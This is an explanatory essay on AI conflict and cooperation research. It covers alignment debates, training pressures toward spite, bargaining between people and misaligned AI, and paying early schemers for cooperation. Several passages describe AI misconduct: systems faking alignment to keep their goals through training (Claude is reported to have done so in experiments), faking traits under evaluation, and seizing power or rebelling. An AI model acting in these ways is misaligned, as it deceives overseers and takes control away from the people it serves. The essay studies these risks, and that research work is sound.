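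Even if one risk is ten times bigger than another, the next researcher might do more good working on the smaller one. Dai proposed as a rule of thumb that about ten times as many people should work on the bigger risk. He counted about 20 people working full time on motivation at the time and none on the corruption of values, so by Christiano's estimate at least two people should have been working on the corruption of values. Christiano accepted the ratio and pointed out that alignment can deserve ten times as many people in total even if the next person would do more good elsewhere. The head counts are years out of date, but the reasoning still applies to any neglected ability.

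Part of the dispute was about who should solve the remaining problems. Shah expected most of them to require changes in how people behave, such as agreeing to be cautious, and was weakly optimistic that people would manage it. Dai asked why the same optimism didn't make the motivation problem less urgent too, since people could agree to delay AI until they had solved it. Shah answered that people find it easier to accept limits on things they don't have yet, and that delaying AI means interfering with something already under way, whereas society hasn't yet settled what to use advanced AI for. Dai thought coordination would probably fail in both cases, so someone should look for technical solutions as well.

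Research on the neglected problems could also be valuable if it failed, because it might show that people would lose most of what they value even if researchers solved motivation. That would be a reason to spend less on motivation and more on persuading governments to slow AI down.

### A line that moves

Kosoy's objection is more basic, because she doubts that the line between motivation and competence is clear enough to base any priorities on. Her example is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system works out what a person wants by watching what they do. The system has to assume something about how people make choices, and if that assumption is bad enough, the system will pursue goals unrelated to the person's.

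Mara's assistant did this on a small scale when it concluded that her country wanted the hills. One observer will call the assistant loyal but mistaken, and another will say it is pursuing the wrong goal. Kosoy objects that the program itself doesn't determine which description is right, so the answer depends on how the observer interprets it.

Kosoy also thinks that where intent alignment is well defined, it is too weak. A well-meaning system might become convinced that it is in a simulation and therefore take drastic action on its user's behalf. Shah replied that a system would hardly count as aligned if it could predict that its user would object and went ahead anyway. Kosoy answered that the system might predict consent, because the user would consent inside the imagined simulation. Shah thought this scenario much less likely than one in which a system has the wrong goals. Kosoy replied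 that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is large and takes a long time to solve.

People who accept the distinction can also disagree about how to apply it, as a puzzle of Dai's shows. In the puzzle, a well-meaning program that imitates a careful person has access to an extremely powerful question-answering machine. The program asks an unsafe question, and in answering it the machine begins to pursue harmful ends of its own. Shah called this a failure of competence in the program and said the combined system has no single motive to assess. Christiano said the combined system is not aligned in situations where the program would ask such a question.

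The disagreement affects the claim that alignment is sufficient. If learning which questions are safe counts as alignment research, successful alignment would have prevented the disaster, but if it counts as competence, an aligned system caused it. The more abilities researchers count as alignment, the closer "alignment is enough" comes to being true by definition, and the less it helps them decide which work they can skip. It is more useful to ask whether anyone is working on a particular failure, whatever they call the work.

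### Critch's ranking of research areas

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, took that more practical approach in 2020. He scored areas of AI research from 1 to 10 by how much they help to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Some of his scores were:

| Research area | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | Companies already have a strong incentive to do it |
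| Staying reliable in new conditions | 1 | Companies already have a strong incentive to do it |
| Training many AI agents together | 2 | It mainly helps companies deploy fleets of agents |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | It can prevent accidents and harm to outsiders |
| Combining many people's preferences into decisions | 7 | Automated government may have to keep up with automated society |
| Holding AI systems accountable | 8 | It also makes their developers easier to hold accountable |
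| Interpreting how AI systems work | 8 | It could help rival institutions and nations cooperate |

Critch thought alignment research was generally unhelpful for preventing such catastrophes. He compared giving everyone a loyal AI system to turning up the volume on each person's ability to act, which doesn't necessarily make a society safer and could speed up its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start by being transparent and visibly fair and beneficial. In a later reply, he attributed the largest share of his estimated risk of catastrophe to causes other than individual systems having the wrong objective.

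The ranking supports parts of the case for cooperative abilities and weakens others. Interpretability scores highly partly because it would help rivals check each other's systems. Research on training agents together scores poorly. Critch thought its most promising branch was cooperation between agents that developers train separately, but he feared that even these agents might learn to cooperate in ways that excluded people.

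Critch's low score for reliability assumes that companies release a product once it reaches a set level of reliability. If that level is 95%, research that gets a system there a year sooner gives the public the system a year earlier but doesn't make it safer. Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. For example, a company that releases its system once its reliability and speed scores add up to 150 might release one that scores 90 for reliability and 60 for speed. If research raises the reliability score to 96, the company can release a system with a speed score of 54, and the public gets a more reliable product. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

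Shah defended research on preferences while accepting much of Critch's outlook. Governments will demand, for example, that AI systems be fair or that they not deceive people into thinking they are human. Developers will need ways to train a system to meet a vague demand and to make sure it still does so in new situations. Those methods come from the two areas that Critch scored lowest. Another reader added that before an AI system could help two people write a contract within limits set by a third, it would have to be able to do what a single person wants.

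Critch's argument from incentives is also weaker for research into what people would endorse on reflection, because companies profit less from finding that out. They could neglect this research even if they invest heavily in preference learning as a whole.

Christiano thought some of the most important work outside alignment was capability research to make AI relatively better at the tasks that help guide society in a good direction. He and Critch could therefore both support work on mediation or verification while disagreeing about alignment. Shah thought he and Critch disagreed mainly about how well governments and other institutions would cope by default. Shah was much more optimistic, but neither had a measurement that could settle the question.

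### Leaving the work to AI assistants

Even if alignment doesn't make these abilities unnecessary, people might not need to develop them now, because aligned AI assistants could do the research later and much faster. Many AI safety plans already depend on handing work to AI in this way. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes his path to safe AI as gaining enough control over AI systems' motives and options to use their labour.

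How soon this could happen depends on which research tasks AI systems can do well. In April 2026, DiGiovanni had the impression that models at the time were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, a topic in bargaining research. This reasoning may be especially hard to delegate to AI because often no quick experiment can show that an argument is wrong.

AI assistants may first be able to take over work with clear procedures, such as running thousands of bargaining games or writing inspection software. People would still have to think of requesting this work and decide what a good result looks like.

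How long a question can wait depends on when people need the answer. Suppose a problem would take human researchers five years, and AI assistants that arrive in two years could solve it in three months. Waiting for them then gives an answer in two years and three months. That is soon enough if rivals will first rely on the answer in year four, but too late if developers will choose their systems' designs next year.

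The Center on Long-Term Risk draws a similar conclusion. It recommends giving less priority to questions that people can probably defer, and more to working out how to use aligned assistants to reduce conflict. Applied to the abilities discussed so far, this suggests:

| Question | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What is the fairest way to divide gains between AI systems? | Mostly | A temporary rule could keep the peace while assistants study it |
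| Which demands should early systems never bind themselves to? | No | A system could make one before anybody has studied it |
| Can a rival inspect the system's design? | No | Changing the design may take longer than a crisis lasts |
| How should people reflect on their values? | Mostly | They need the answer only when they begin to reflect in earnest |
| How can people avoid bad arguments when they reflect? | No | Many already discuss such questions with AI systems |
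| How can AI forecast ordinary events better? | Yes | Companies are already paying for it |

The two rows about reflection follow a distinction Christiano made. He thought that people could fairly easily postpone the problem of how to deliberate, but that helping them avoid errors along the way might be more urgent.

Some preparation also takes practice. The Center proposes measuring how today's models behave in cooperation problems, studying what feedback people give AI systems in conflicts, and training current systems to cooperate. A developer that had never tried this would be learning how while its systems were already negotiating. Rivals might also be slow to trust a bargaining standard designed by one company's loyal assistant, and would more easily accept an open standard that independent researchers had published before the dispute began.

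Leaving the research to AI assistants works only if they can be trusted by the time they can do it. The Center warns that AI systems might become misaligned beyond correction before they can contribute much to research on conflict. People would then face the systems for which that research matters most without having done the work they put off.

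## What can be done if intent alignment fails

If developers build a powerful AI system with goals nobody intended and can no longer correct it, it is too late to give the system good aims, but choices made earlier in training may still affect how it behaves in a dispute. Getting a system to care about everything people care about takes precise control, but keeping it from valuing other agents' losses might take less, because such spite is one broad trait.

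Most proposals for cases where intent alignment fails would change a system's goals rather than add a cooperative capability. They still count as independent of intent alignment because they could help after alignment has failed. For example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips is misaligned, but if it has no spite, people would find it easier to reach a settlement with it than with a spiteful system.

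### Preferences that leave less room for a deal

Clifton calls preferences *conflict-prone* if they shrink the range of outcomes an agent prefers to fighting. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, both prefer any split that gives each more than the $30 it expects from war.

An agent is *spiteful* if, at least in some circumstances, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton count vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group as spite. Suppose states A and B can split $100 or fight a war that leaves each with $30, and A dislikes each dollar B gets half as much as it likes getting one itself. War is then worth 30 − ½ × 30 = 15 to A, and a share of x is worth x − ½(100 − x), so A accepts a deal only if x is above about 43. If B is equally spiteful, the range of shares for A that both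 states accept shrinks from 30–70 to about 43–57.

*Risk-seeking* has a similar effect. If A likes an even chance of $100 as much as a guaranteed $65, war is worth about $45 to it after losses, so it rejects an offer of $40. An *unforgiving* agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. Two unforgiving agents that each want 60% are in the same position as the AI successors that had to demand 60%, except that nobody chose the unforgiving agents' demands.

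Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would be so spiteful or unforgiving that it would lose nothing by going to war. Milder spite or unforgivingness still makes the ordinary causes of war more dangerous. When only splits between 43 and 57 are acceptable to both sides, a small mistake about the other's strength can lead one side to make an offer the other will refuse.

### How training could select for spite

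A developer could have two AI systems run rival delivery firms in a simulated city. A system that works all day scores 10. It can instead spend part of the day sabotaging its rival, which lowers its own score by 2 and the rival's by 5. The first number in each cell is system 1's score.

| | System 2 works | System 2 sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1 works** | 10, 10 | 5, 8 |
| **System 1 sabotages** | 8, 5 | 3, 3 |

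If training rewards each system for its own score, the systems learn to work, because sabotage always lowers the saboteur's score by 2. But sabotage also lowers the rival's score by 5. If the developer instead keeps whichever system scores higher and discards the other, a saboteur gains 3 points relative to its rival, whatever the rival does. A saboteur beats an honest worker by 8 to 5. After enough rounds of selection, both systems sabotage and each scores 3, when each would have scored 10 if both had worked.

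This pressure depends on the form of the contest. If 100 systems competed and the developer compared each with the average of the others, harming one rival would lower that average by only about 0.05, too little to justify a loss of 2. In head-to-head matches, the pressure stays strong however many systems take part.

A system might learn sabotage only as a tactic and drop it when the contest ends. It might also come to want its rivals to fail, since a system with that desire would win the same matches. Macé and colleagues focus on the desire because agents generally try to preserve their preferences, so this one could last long after training.

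Spite could also develop in other ways. An agent that others know to be spiteful can get better terms when bargaining, because they believe it will fight even when fighting would badly harm it. A system trained to imitate people could copy their habit of taking revenge when it gains them nothing. Training might also settle on a rule that any betrayal brings endless punishment. If the threat prevents all betrayal, the punishment never happens, so training never corrects its harshness.

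### Removing the pressure without knowing the goal

Developers could remove much of the pressure on a system to want its rivals to do badly without predicting what else it will want. Suppose they hope it will learn to care about satisfied customers, but it might instead learn to care about high ratings or full vans. Head-to-head selection favours a system that wants its rival to have unhappy customers, low ratings or empty vans. Scoring each system on its own results removes that incentive in all three cases. Similarly, someone watching human evolution could hardly have predicted everything people would value, but could have predicted from the competition between them that they would sometimes want to harm each other.

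The argument depends on training still shaping the system's goals. Once a system understands that it is in training and has a goal of its own, it may perform well only to get through training with that goal intact. Claude has already behaved this way in some experiments. Changing the scoring then changes how the system behaves while developers are watching, but not its goals, so a system that was already spiteful would learn to hide its spite.

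Developers therefore have to act early, and Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of whether early changes would last. In one, a system's early motives harden into its final goal. Developers would then need to predict which motives their training produces and what those motives turn into. In the other, the order of events matters little, and the result depends on what training rewards and which solutions neural networks tend to find. Less competitive scoring would then help only if networks don't tend towards deceptive solutions. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that either route would work, but think some measures may take little enough effort to be worth trying.

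Developers could make AI systems less spiteful by replacing zero-sum contests in training with other tasks that teach the same skills. They could also filter vengeful behaviour out of the examples a system imitates, or search for situations that provoke spite and penalise spiteful responses. But they would need to preserve useful punishment, since an agent that never retaliates invites exploitation. One possible test is to let a system give up some of its own reward to hurt a cheat it will never meet again, with nobody watching. An agent that punishes only to deter others has no reason to do this, so doing it would suggest spite.

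### Which misaligned systems would be less dangerous

Lukas Finnveden makes a broader case for influencing misaligned systems in Forethought's *Project Ideas*. He considers what traits people should want in such a system if it seizes power or could do so. It might have to deal with humans who can still fight back, other misaligned systems, or even distant alien civilisations. He would prefer it to have no spite, to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, and to care a little about people getting what they want. If a system can use most of the universe, the solar system would be a tiny share of its resources, so even slight concern might be enough for it to leave the solar system to people.

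Finnveden considers all of this much worse than successful alignment. The approach is appealing because these traits might be easier to influence than a willingness to accept correction, which some researchers think is unnatural for a capable agent. He proposes studying how training data, prompts and training methods shape the "personalities" of language models. Researchers could, for example, compare models trained only on zero-sum games with models also trained on cooperative ones.

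The main uncertainty is whether a trait measured in the laboratory would persist in a world that people no longer control. Finnveden worries that extra training on test cases may work only for cases like those tested. Developers could also train several models under different conditions and deploy the one with the best traits, but he calls this a desperate measure, partly because a model that knew which traits they were looking for could fake them.

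### A war between people and AI

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory of war to people and misaligned AI. It considers systems with roughly human-level power, because much weaker ones would pose little risk and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with people.

Suppose an AI side and people dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20% of them. If both think the AI side has a 30% chance of winning, the AI side expects 0.3 × 80 = 24 from war and people expect 0.7 × 80 = 56. Both prefer any deal that gives the AI side between 24 and 44. But if the AI side puts its own chance at 70% and people put theirs at 60%, the AI side expects 56 from war and people expect 48. That adds up to 104, more than the 100 available, so no deal can satisfy both.

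Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of winning a war, the two sides have never fought one, and each may analyse the same evidence differently. People may refuse to believe that AI systems could fight at all. If people are certain of winning, they expect 80 from war and will offer at most 20, which the AI side will accept only if it puts its own chance of winning at 25% or less.

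Shifts in power make agreements harder to trust. AI systems may improve quickly and in sudden jumps, which would make people the declining state in Fearon's argument. People might then attack early, and the AI systems might expect this and attack first. Some compromises would themselves shift power. Letting a system improve itself a little would make it stronger, and accepting an off-switch would weaken it in every later negotiation.

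The two sides may also be unable to limit a war once it starts. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and leaves the other with nothing. Restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show it too. Shared conventions, such as sparing each other's civilians, can give human enemies that confidence. AI systems may have no civilians for humans to spare, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

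Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and making humans and AI systems more similar. People could also publish a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster, or give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Better measurement and limits on growth address the causes of war directly. Giving AI systems territory is more doubtful, because a misaligned system could use it as a secure base to grow stronger, which would worsen the shift in power.

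### Paying a system not to rebel

A misaligned system may have little to lose by rebelling, since people will shut it down or retrain it if it openly pursues its own goal. To give such systems something to lose, Tom Davidson's *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* (2023) recommends that people credibly commit to rewarding systems that cooperated when betrayal would have helped AI take over. People would pay after AI had transformed the economy, when they could easily afford large rewards and could more easily check which systems had cooperated.

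Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) applies the idea to systems that already conspire against their developers but are too weak to be likely to take over. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Linkpost*, explains that such systems may have no better option than a deal, whereas a system strong enough to take over would probably refuse. An early system could reveal its misalignment in return for payment, which would help people prepare for more dangerous ones.

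The price depends on the system's attitude to risk. A system that cares only about its average number of paperclips, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, will accept nothing less than half of the universe. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore recommends training systems to value each extra dollar less than the last. In its main example, a system with wealth of w dollars has the utility

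u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

which can never exceed 1. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is then worth at most 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, a payment of x is worth 0.51 × u(x), which passes 0.5 at about $394. If it trusted them 90%, about $81 would be enough. But if it put its chance of a successful rebellion at 95% and its chance of being paid at 90%, no amount of money would persuade it.

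Such a system seems absurdly cautious, and more caution isn't always safer. An even more risk-averse system might choose a nearly certain theft of $10 over working for a larger but less certain payment. Forethought also warns against combining such risk aversion with the sole aim of maximising human welfare. A system with both might try to wipe out humanity to rule out a tiny chance of some worse fate.

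Early experiments have tested models' attitudes to risk more than deals with them. Forethought describes experiments from 2026 in which language models trained to be cautious with small stakes were substantially, though imperfectly, cautious with astronomical ones. In September, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reported that training a model's general character could also make it risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. The models had between 9 and 31 billion parameters, and the amount of training text mattered most. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the models' cooperation. None of these models had a real opportunity to take over the world, so the experiments can't show that a model would turn down such an opportunity.

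A deal also requires the system to trust people. Developers control nearly everything it sees and may have made it many fake offers during testing. One commenter on Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* doubts that a company can guarantee promises about the distant future, when it may no longer have the power to keep them, and worries that broken promises would damage human credibility. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research avoids part of this problem in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* by recommending deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. Small regular payments could also build a record that a system can check, although it would still have to trust the people who showed it the record.

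Developers might not need to negotiate with some systems. Alex Mallen, in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, argues that developers should consider satisfying unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the system behaving dangerously. For example, if a system only wants a high score from its training process, developers could give it one. Refusing would give the system a reason to work against them.

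### Who gains from better bargaining

Making a misaligned system better at bargaining could help it get more of what it wants at people's expense. In Goldstein's example, people expect 56 from war, and the best deal for the AI side also leaves them with 56. Suppose a clumsy system fails to reach a deal half the time, which leads to war, and otherwise settles for 34, leaving people with 66. People then average 61. A skilled system that always reached a deal and took 44 would leave them with 56, so they would be worse off on average even though there was never a war.

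But the average doesn't show the risk of losing everything. War gives people a 70% chance of keeping 80 and a 30% chance of keeping nothing. With the clumsy system, their overall chance of losing everything is 15%. The skilled system removes that risk but lowers the amount they keep on average by 5. Anyone mainly worried about extinction should accept that trade. Avoiding war may matter even more if the two sides would otherwise carry out threats to cause suffering, since the result could be worse than extinction.

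This defence of better bargaining depends on the deal lasting and on people being a party to it. A system that used its 44 to grow stronger could demand the rest later, and two misaligned systems could collude to divide everything between themselves.

Removing spite is safer in this respect, because it makes a system willing to settle for less. In the two-state example, A's minimum share falls from about 43 to 30 when it stops minding B's gains. The same change could hurt people if the system shared some of their values, because a misaligned rival might then offer it worse terms. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful the system is, or may have made their own commitments before they could find out.
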